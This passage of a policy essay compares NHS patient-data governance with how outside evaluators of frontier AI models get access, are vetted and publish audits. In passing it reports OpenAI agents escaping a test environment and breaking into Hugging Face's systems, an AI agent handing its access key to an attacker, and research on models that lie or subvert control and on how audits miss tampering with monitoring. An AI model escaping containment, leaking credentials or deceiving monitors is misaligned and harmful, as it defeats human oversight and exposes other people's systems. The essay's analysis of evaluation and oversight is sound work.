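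The matrix doesn't fully reflect this. It marks access persistence as "not applicable" to reading a model's internals, training data or evaluation results, but a former evaluator whose account could still open the training data would be an obvious problem. The matrix also gives no rating for stolen credentials under "environment and scaffolding", although the paper lists login tokens as part of this kind of access.

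Black-box access can also be dangerous if the wrong people get it, because even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes the helpful-only version of a model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests.

The best protection against leftover access is an end date that the system enforces automatically. The NDIT's security policy removes accounts after three months of inactivity. Under this rule, an evaluator who finished a four-week test and never logged in again would keep a working account for another three months. If a thief used the account during that time, it would not count as inactive. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys, checks for dormant accounts and a checklist for ending an evaluation.

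### How METR guards developers' secrets

Evaluators are attractive targets because one evaluator may have access to unreleased models from several developers. In February, METR (2026) described how it protects the information developers share with it. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only within a project. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers testing a model can query it or read its answers.

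METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, then trains them one-on-one. The training includes mock questioning by someone trying to get secrets out of them. METR's policy warns about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry that shows on a meeting room's display or a bet on a public prediction market. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can help an outsider work out which models it can access. Staff log in with hardware-backed credentials, mostly from approved devices, and outside experts test METR's security at least once a year.

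Under the policy, staff also may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and they should avoid sweeping comparisons, such as saying that one company has nothing close to another's capabilities. These rules prevent leaks, but they also keep some of the best-informed people outside the companies from speaking freely about them.

In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, in March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently disabled the login page. An attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal the key it used to access an AI company's public models. The attacker also installed their own key so they could return. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its tests often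 produce heavy traffic and odd errors, and because the company had given it free credits with no spending limit.

In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to hold results from public models only, but it also contained some material from sensitive ones. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the hackers had exploited it.

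METR's separation of projects kept the attacker from reaching sensitive models in March, because the researcher had no access to them. The separation partly failed in May, when someone put data in the wrong place. Background checks would have prevented neither incident, because METR's own staff made the mistakes in good faith. Limits on what each account can access helped more. METR has since hired a security lead, made its credentials expire sooner and moved its public website onto separate systems.

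### An access register for a frontier model

The NDIT's DPIA went wrong partly because it described who should have access rather than who had it. A list of working accounts would have included suppliers' engineers. A developer could keep such a list for each frontier model and generate it from the system's live permissions so that it stays accurate.

NHS England's processing instructions are a reasonable starting point. They name Palantir and IQVIA as processors, name Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as subprocessors, and bar access from outside the UK. A register for a model would need to go down to individuals, and to include people whose work has nothing to do with evaluation. Some illustrative entries:

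| Person or program | Employer | What they can reach | Why | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Nonprofit | Activations of one model version, read only | To look for sandbagging | On the last day of the test |
| Research engineer | Developer | Weights, read and write | To train the next version | When they change jobs |
| Data worker | Contractor | A sample of users' conversations | To rate the model's answers | When the batch is finished |
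| Support engineer | Cloud company | Servers that hold the weights | To repair faults | After each repair |
| AI agent | Developer | Code and test logs | To find a software bug | When the task is finished |

Each entry should also give the approver, the country the person works from, the date they last used the access and whether they can change other people's permissions. The developer should record who holds the encryption keys, since a cloud engineer who can reach encrypted weights but not the keys poses much less risk. AI agents belong on the list because they hold credentials and, as METR learned, may reveal them to anyone who asks.

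Publishing the names would help attackers choose whom to target. The developer could instead publish totals by employer and type of access, much as NHS England eventually did for its 3 administrators and 33 other engineers. It could also let an independent auditor compare the full register with the live system, and it should tell the auditor before creating any new class of administrator. The National Data Guardian, by contrast, learned of the NDIT's supplier access from the press.

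A register would also help evaluators. RUSI's framework covers only outside evaluators and independent researchers, so it can't show how their access compares with that of contractors or cloud staff. If a developer told an evaluator that white-box access was too dangerous while dozens of contractors already had it, the register would reveal the double standard. The developer might have a good reason, such as contractors working on locked-down machines, but it could then offer the evaluator the same terms.

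### The costs of vetting

Slow approvals can defeat the purpose of narrow permissions. Suppliers' staff asked for broad access to the NDIT because they were tired of applying for narrow access. A holder that wants people to use narrow permissions has to grant them quickly, perhaps by approving together all the datasets that a particular job always needs. Evaluators have even less time to spare because, as Charnock and colleagues note, they often get little time with a model. A month of security checks would use up a four-week test if the test period had already begun. Developers and evaluators could avoid this by completing the checks before a model is ready.

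Vetting also excludes people who pose no particular threat. Government clearance often depends on where someone has lived, which is a problem for a field whose researchers move between countries. A nationality rule would be even cruder. Anthropic's customers were subject to one in June, when the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Academics may fail vetting because they can't afford enough security. Hurel and colleagues suggest a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's security before it gets access, and a university group of three people can't match METR's managed devices, monitoring and outside audits. The group would need far less security of its own if it worked in a secure workspace run by someone else. Lighter checks would also be enough for tests that only query a public model.

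Checks on evaluators can reveal their plans to the developer. Hurel and colleagues propose that the developer review evaluators' query patterns to catch anyone copying the model. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions private. The developer could monitor the volume and timing of queries and leave any review of their content to an independent party.

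The most serious drawback of vetting, which has no close parallel in health, is that an AI developer chooses who will examine it and can turn down a harsh critic by citing security. The evaluators it accepts have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but much of its work depends on model access and free credits from companies it assesses.

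An independent body could reduce this problem by accrediting evaluators once, for all developers, on published criteria for competence, independence and security. A developer could still object to a particular person, but the body would decide, and only on specific evidence such as a past leak or a job at a rival. Developers would probably resist this arrangement for access to weights and training methods, where one bad decision could do them serious harm. They have less reason to resist it for queries, because a mistake would do little harm and they could use the register to identify which account to close.

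## Audit and the right to publish findings

The word "audit" can mean two things. A compliance audit checks that a recipient kept to the terms of access, for example by deleting its copy of the records on time. An assurance audit checks whether the holder's claims about its asset are true, such as a developer's claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon. Health bodies mostly carry out compliance audits because they worry about what a company will do with patients' data, while evaluators of frontier models mostly carry out assurance audits because outsiders worry about the model and its developer.

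Who controls the report matters more when external parties examine an AI developer than when a health body audits a company, because the health body generally wants to know what the audit finds and the developer may not.

### Audits of health data partnerships

NHS Digital supplied national health records to researchers and companies until it merged into NHS England in 2023. It audited some of these recipients and published the audit reports. The auditors checked where a recipient kept the records, who could open them and whether it had deleted them when required. A recipient that fell short usually had to agree to a list of corrections and a follow-up review. This was lenient, but publication at least let patients see which organisations had broken their data-sharing terms.

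After the 2017 ruling against the Royal Free, the regulator required the trust to commission an outside audit of Streams, DeepMind's kidney app, and the trust hired the law firm Linklaters. The summary that the trust published in 2018 was favourable. Linklaters concluded that the trust was using Streams lawfully, that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, and that nothing cast doubt on the security of the data. It also pointed out that Streams did not use AI. The app followed a simple decision tree that the whole NHS used.

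*Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) reports that three of the recommendations concerned DeepMind. The company should have an explicit duty to tell the trust if it thinks an instruction breaks data protection law. It should keep auditing what its staff do when they access the systems remotely. The two parties should also terminate a January 2016 memorandum about services they had planned to develop.

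The audit's scope was narrower than its conclusion might suggest. Digital Health reported in 2017 that the ICO wanted an audit of the trial, but King describes an audit of the trust's current arrangements. By 2018 clinicians were using Streams to treat patients, so Linklaters was not examining the test that had got the trust into trouble. A favourable report on the live app could show that the trust had fixed its arrangements, but couldn't justify the original transfer of 1.6 million records. The trust chose its own auditor, though it had to share the results with the ICO. In July 2019 the ICO accepted that the trust had done everything it had promised.

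In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid public figures to review its health work and report every year. The panel published its first report after the ICO's ruling, later the same week. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google, and the panel came to an end. The panel existed only as long as the company wanted it, so no regulator or hospital had a say in its closure.

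In March 2017, DeepMind also announced a tamper-evident log of access to patient data. Each entry would record a use of the data and the reason for it. The log would combine a hash of each new entry with the hash of everything before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. A hospital that had kept a recent hash could then detect the change. There is no public evidence that a hospital ever used the log with real patients. Even a working log could prove that nobody had rewritten an entry, but not that the stated reason was true or that every use had been recorded.

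Most NHS bodies apparently don't routinely check even ordinary logs for misuse. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (2026) describes an investigation by Sky News and the Health Service Journal, based on freedom of information requests to NHS organisations. NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 (14%) to the ICO. The low share isn't necessarily a failing, because organisations don't have to report breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. More worryingly, only 54 of the 134 organisations that replied said they routinely searched patient records for possible breaches. The other 80 may know of fewer breaches simply because they look less often, so the total is a poor guide to how much misuse there is.

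An AI developer could make the same mistake with evaluators' accounts, where a tamper-evident log would help both sides. The developer could use it to show what an evaluator had done, and the evaluator to show which version of the model it had tested. But the log would provide little evidence of whether the developer's claims about that model are true.

### Testing a developer's argument

METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a good example of an assurance audit. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. METR read the argument and some non-public material, and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted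 one missing answer as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that people read the original. This was sensible, because readers of the updated version alone wouldn't have learned that the company had first offered a worse argument. A compliance audit would have missed the weakness of that first argument, because a weak argument doesn't breach any terms of access.

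METR also examined Anthropic's redactions when it reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) explains that it saw the full text and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its public reasons were good. This gave readers an outside opinion on redactions they could not check themselves.

A 2026 investigation at OpenAI was far more restricted. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information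 from their report.

### What METR can publish about Anthropic

Incidents like this one increased the pressure for closer scrutiny, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The following month, six METR employees received company equipment and desks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported. The fullest account of the terms is Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site that quotes Anthropic at length. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing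 resident examiners inside the largest banks.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

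Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR. Less access may be reasonable for a specialist who only needs to test one kind of risk, but the narrower task doesn't explain the narrower right to publish, because a finding about biological weapons could matter as much to the public as anything METR discovers.

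METR's first major report after the announcement, a 5 November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, did not follow the narrow redaction rule. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their content.

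The UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade then tried to see the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, repeating the company's reasons and refusing to give the committee either the full report or the missing parts. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

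The committee had good reason to ask. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agrees with these conclusions, but its agreement supports them only modestly, because a reputation for fast progress helps a company attract customers and investors. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which makes a second reader more valuable.

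That reader could be the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, rather than a parliamentary committee. Its staff could read the full report and tell MPs whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions, without revealing that evidence. Anthropic might object that every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but the risk from two or three people who already handle developers' secrets seems small compared with the benefit.

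### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire differ in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert the company's control during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and intends to test the company's monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for alignment problems such as deception. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs.

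OpenAI lets the assessors publish independently but can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit before the company fixes it. But without a fixed limit on the delay, a company could hold back an unwelcome finding until after the model's release, when it would be much less useful.

Apollo will publish two reports. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, OpenAI could keep the remark out of the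 report by declining to confirm it. This restriction is partly reasonable, because employees can be mistaken and an evaluator should look for better evidence than a chance remark, but that evidence is likely to be on OpenAI's own systems. Apollo's main protection is that it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more access as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This right is useful because evaluators seldom know at the start what they will need, and a company could otherwise weaken an audit through a series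 of small refusals that outsiders never hear about.

But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. Its public report will therefore leave out the risks of internal use, which were Apollo's main reason for wanting evaluators inside companies. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under examination.

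Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some caution is understandable because these are pilots, but the approved list is still hard to defend, since employees with serious concerns are the least likely to want the company told first.

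### Leaving an audit silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that had required it to submit some evaluations for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

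The terms had two weaknesses, both of which METR disclosed. Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that this judgement was subjective and that the text does not mention the companies' removal of some interesting supporting details.

A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. If one of five companies withdrew after seeing a damaging draft, readers would see a report on four and have no way of knowing about the fifth. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2026, but such a withdrawal would make the published results look better than the full set.

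METR also acknowledged that it depended on the companies' goodwill. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary good practice, but setting a high bar for challenging redactions is a concession. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards.

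### How much an audit can establish

An auditor can have access and the right to publish without readers knowing how much confidence to place in a favourable result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on an audit's conclusion. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator can see. A higher assurance level requires deeper access to the model, as well as more time, staff interviews and independent evidence.

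| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, some internal documents | Skilfully hidden abilities, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
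| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's statements for anything the auditor can't check. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the company had followed its release procedure. The auditor tries to detect lying by the company only at AAL-3 and above. The highest level also requires tamper-evident logs, similar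 to the log DeepMind announced for hospitals in 2017.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would get more work if companies followed the recommendations, but they are unusually frank about what cheaper audits would fail to find.

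It also warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a company's main product is well protected while a more dangerous model runs inside the company with fewer controls. Transluce's public report will cover only released models, which makes this error more likely. The paper recommends auditing the company as a whole and stating what the conclusion depends on, so that readers can tell when it no longer holds.

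The new arrangements don't exactly match the levels of the scale. Transluce's pilot includes access to internal documents that an AAL-1 auditor might not see, but it lasts only six weeks. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, and may give it more access to staff than that level requires. The arrangement doesn't reach AAL-3, which requires that auditors have the authority to examine any area of concern and be paid by someone other than the company.

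### Trading model access for data

Developers resist granting deep access more than they resist extra queries, so it would help to know whether evaluators could manage with more queries instead. Goyal and colleagues tested this on three kinds of audit. In each, they trained a small neural network, the probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's access to the model ($\ell$), from the final answers alone to all the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's calculation. They also varied the amount of data ($n$), measured by the number of queries, and the computing power ($p$), measured by the size of the probe.

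For each combination they recorded $P(\ell, n, p)$, the best result that any of their probe designs achieved. They then drew level curves through the combinations that performed equally well, so that

$$P(\ell, n, p) = c$$

for some fixed quality $c$. If a curve connects a combination of deep access and few queries with one of shallow access and many queries, the auditor can exchange one resource for the other. If adding queries never brings the auditor up to the curve, no exchange is possible.

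The first audit measured fairness, defined in the paper as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. It used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give yes-or-no answers. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, whereas deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, which the auditor can see without looking inside the model.

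In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer who secretly answered a different question from the one asked. Success depended on the auditor's level of access. The paper scores detection from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. With all the hidden layers, the average rose to about 0.7. The layer nearest the input helped because it still carried information about the question that later layers had lost.

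The third audit tested for lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. A probe given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models.

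However, these probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made the result worse. The models in the training examples had lied because someone told them to. Evaluators are more interested in models that lie without being told to, so the high scores probably overstate how useful the probes would be in a real audit.

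The results depend on several other assumptions. The researchers knew the right answers in advance and had full access to every model, which a real auditor wouldn't. The classifiers in the first two audits had only five inputs each, and the level curves show the best of 64 runs, which overstates the probes' performance. The developer also cheated in a simple way, by running the wrong question and handing over everything the model computed from it. A more determined developer might forge internals that matched the right question. Access in the study meant looking at hidden layers and didn't include fine-tuning, documents or conversations with staff, so the study can't show whether evaluators need to work inside a company.

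Even so, it gives both sides a better way to negotiate than arguing over access in general. Thousands of extra queries in place of access to the model's internals would be a fair offer to someone who measures bias, but a poor one to someone who suspects that the developer is manipulating the test. For lie detection, the last hidden layer might be a reasonable compromise. A requirement based on one model could still be wrong for another, since full access raised the score by 0.21 for one of the four language models and by only 0.08 for another.

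### Who can dismiss the auditor

The same party often chooses an auditor, limits its report and can end its work. The table compares four of the arrangements.

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Who pays | Who controls the report | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linklaters on Streams | The hospital trust, because the ICO required an audit | The trust | The trust published it and had to share the results with the ICO | The trust, but it would still have owed the ICO an audit |
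| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and offices from Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | OpenAI decides on any access beyond the agreed pilot |
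| METR on four companies | METR, with each company's agreement | METR's donors, with model access from the companies | METR, subject to each company's redactions | Each company, for its own part |

The evaluators of AI models have more control over their reports than one might expect, and neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee for this work. But no regulator requires their evaluations as the ICO required the Streams audit, although lawmakers have proposed bills on evaluators. The Royal Free could have replaced Linklaters but could not have avoided an audit. An AI company could end its arrangement with one of these evaluators, though it would break a public promise and probably get some bad publicity.

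Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

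The objection about closeness is serious, but METR's criticism of the February risk report shows that its ties to Anthropic haven't kept it from embarrassing the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The comparison with bank supervision therefore applies to the desks and laptops but not to the examiners' authority.

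Commercial ties could be a bigger problem than social ones. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody mentions a sale.

Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies from financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait for a period before moving to or from a company they audit. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion instead of just noting a gap. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

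Some improvements don't have to wait for such a body. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which would let readers compare its terms with those of other evaluators. Developers could also agree to announce the start of every audit, give public notice before ending one early, and let the evaluator say which questions it had not yet answered. A company could still dismiss an auditor who was close to a damaging finding, but it would have to disclose that it was ending the audit early.

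## Consent, opt-outs and the people in the training data

Contracts and audits bind the holder and the recipient, but the information they share often comes from people who had no part in the agreement. These include hospital patients and the novelists, website owners and chatbot users whose words are in an AI developer's training data. Health systems have rules for when they must ask patients for consent, when they can rely on an opt-out and when someone else can decide. AI developers have settled far fewer of these questions, and in the United States judges have been deciding some of them.

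### Permission to use one patient's record

The strongest form of permission is explicit consent, where a person agrees to a use that someone has explained to them. UK Biobank recruited its volunteers this way. Their consent is broad, because nobody in 2006 could have listed the studies researchers would propose twenty years later, but each volunteer signed a form and can withdraw.

Clinicians rely on implied consent when they use a patient's records for treatment. The National Data Guardian gives the example of a hospital clinician opening the notes of a patient whom a GP has referred.

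Under an opt-out, the health body uses the record unless the patient objects. England's national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, covers research and planning. A body acting for patients can also give approval in their place. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows the use of confidential records without consent when asking everyone would be impractical and anonymous data wouldn't be sufficient. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which includes lay members, advises on each application. The Health Research Authority then decides on research applications, and the health secretary decides on other uses.

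All of these permissions could apply in the same year to the record of a 63-year-old woman with diabetes who joined UK Biobank in 2008.

| Use of her record | Permission | Would the national opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment: a hospital eye specialist reads her GP's referral | Implied consent | No |
| Planning: an NHS body counts local diabetes patients from de-identified records | None from her | No |
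| Planning: the same body sends named records to a contractor to plan clinics | Section 251 approval | Usually |
| Research: a university links the named records of a million patients | Section 251 approval | Usually |
| Research: a company studies UK Biobank's data | Her explicit consent | No |

In the last row, her specific agreement to join UK Biobank takes precedence over her general objection, so she would have to withdraw from UK Biobank separately. If she opted out and assumed that only her doctors would use her record from then on, she would be wrong in two of the four cases.

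### care.data and the 2021 GP collection

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a programme to copy information from GP records into a national database and link it with hospital records. The programme would include patients unless they told their GP they objected. In January 2014 the NHS sent a leaflet to households, but the leaflet didn't use the name care.data or include an opt-out form. In a BBC poll the next month, only 29% of adults remembered getting it.

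Patients also couldn't tell who would use the data. NHS England talked mainly about research and better care, but newspapers then reported that an earlier NHS body had supplied 13 years of hospital records to a society of actuaries, whose work helps insurers set prices. GPs objected too, since they were responsible for the records as data controllers. NHS England paused the programme in February 2014, tried to restart it in a few pilot areas and closed it in July 2016 without collecting the GP records.

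By then about 1.2 million people had objected to the national data body sharing their identifiable records. In 2015 the body, later called NHS Digital, admitted that it had failed to act on about 700,000 of these objections. Part of the problem was the wording of the objection it had offered patients. Applied literally, it could have stopped them from receiving invitations to cancer screening, so the body could not safely carry it out.

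NHS Digital tried again in May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It planned to start collecting GP records on 1 July, with codes in place of names, and gave patients until 23 June to keep their records out. This time it did not send a leaflet to every household. Doctors' organisations asked for a delay and campaigners threatened to sue. More than a million people registered a national opt-out in June, and the total soon reached about 5% of patients.

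Many of the patients who opted out had probably used the wrong form. The national opt-out, which took a few minutes online, limited what NHS Digital could pass on but did not stop it from collecting patients' records. To stop collection, patients had to give a separate form to their GP practice. NHS Digital also planned to keep the data it had already collected from patients who objected later.

The government moved the start of the collection to September and then dropped the date. Ministers said the collection would begin only when NHS Digital could delete the data of people who opted out late, when researchers could work on the records in a secure environment, and when patients knew more about the plan. These conditions were sensible, and NHS Digital could have met all of them before it set the first date.

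Both programmes assumed that people who didn't opt out had agreed, though most didn't know they were being asked. Opt-outs of this kind also harm research, because people who opt out in anger at one programme remain opted out of other studies, including ones they might have supported.

### What an opt-out leaves out

The national opt-out does not apply to the Federated Data Platform that Palantir runs. The National Data Guardian explains that the opt-out covers only secondary purposes such as research and planning, and that the NHS currently uses the platform only to support care. This reason would no longer hold if the NHS started using the platform for research.

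The distinction is clear for a surgeon's operating list but less clear for national figures on cancer waiting times, which also pass through the platform, because officials use them both to run services and to plan them. NHS England has a second justification for collecting these figures, which is that the opt-out does not apply when the law requires an organisation to supply the data. Both justifications may be correct, but opting out has not helped patients who did so to avoid Palantir.

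De-identified data are also outside the opt-out, which protects only confidential patient information, meaning information about someone's health or care that could identify them. Once an NHS body has removed enough identifiers to meet the regulator's standard for anonymity, the opt-out no longer applies. The weakness of this rule is that people can disagree about how much is enough, and the dispute over the Foresight model was partly about whether coded records were still personal data. medConfidential would avoid the question by using only the data of people who want it used. That would respect patients' wishes more fully, but a count of hospital beds that left out 5% of patients would be wrong, and the error would be larger in places where many people had opted out.

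Doctors have begun to use their position as data controllers. In May 2026 the doctors' union, the BMA, reminded patients that they could opt out and urged GP practices to take collective action focused on their agreements to share data outside the practice (BMA, 2026). It also wanted the NHS App to show patients who had opened their records and why. This audit trail would include access for treatment and through the Federated Data Platform, neither of which patients can prevent by opting out.

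### What the public asked for in 2020

*Foundations of Fairness* is a study of what people in the UK think about companies and other outsiders using NHS data. Understanding Patient Data commissioned it with NHS England, and the research agency Hopkins Van Mil carried it out. Hopkins Van Mil's *What do people think about 'fair' uses of data* describes how the agency began with three round tables for 30 patient representatives. The agency then ran citizens' juries with 60 people, who heard evidence and debated it, and surveyed 2,095 people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that supported the work, says the juries met in Taunton, Leeds and London in September 2019 and the survey ran in January 2020.

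The survey found that 82% of people expected the NHS to publish information about its data partnerships, and 74% thought the public should be involved in decisions about how the data are used. 81% thought the benefits should be distributed across the NHS, not stay with the hospital that made the deal. But 63% hadn't known that the NHS gave third parties access to data, so at least 37% of the sample wanted the public involved in decisions about a practice they had only just heard of.

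There is reason for some caution about the survey figures. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness* notes that the sample came from an online panel of over 600,000 members and that the researchers based the questions partly on what the juries had said. Respondents can easily agree that the public should be involved, but that doesn't mean they would take part themselves. The juries are better evidence because their members had time to hear arguments and change their minds.

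The study concluded that the NHS should decide on third-party access through a transparent process with external oversight, and that the public should have a say because the data come from their use of the health service. The NHS could meet these conditions without asking each patient to approve each project.

### Weights and memorised data

Developers train model weights on the work of millions of people, but no weight belongs to any of them in the way a blood test belongs to a patient, so there is no equivalent of a patient to ask for consent.

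A general-purpose model can memorise personal data, such as a private person's address, just as a model trained on patient records can. Regulators disagree about whether this means the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant, whether by attacking the model directly or by querying it.

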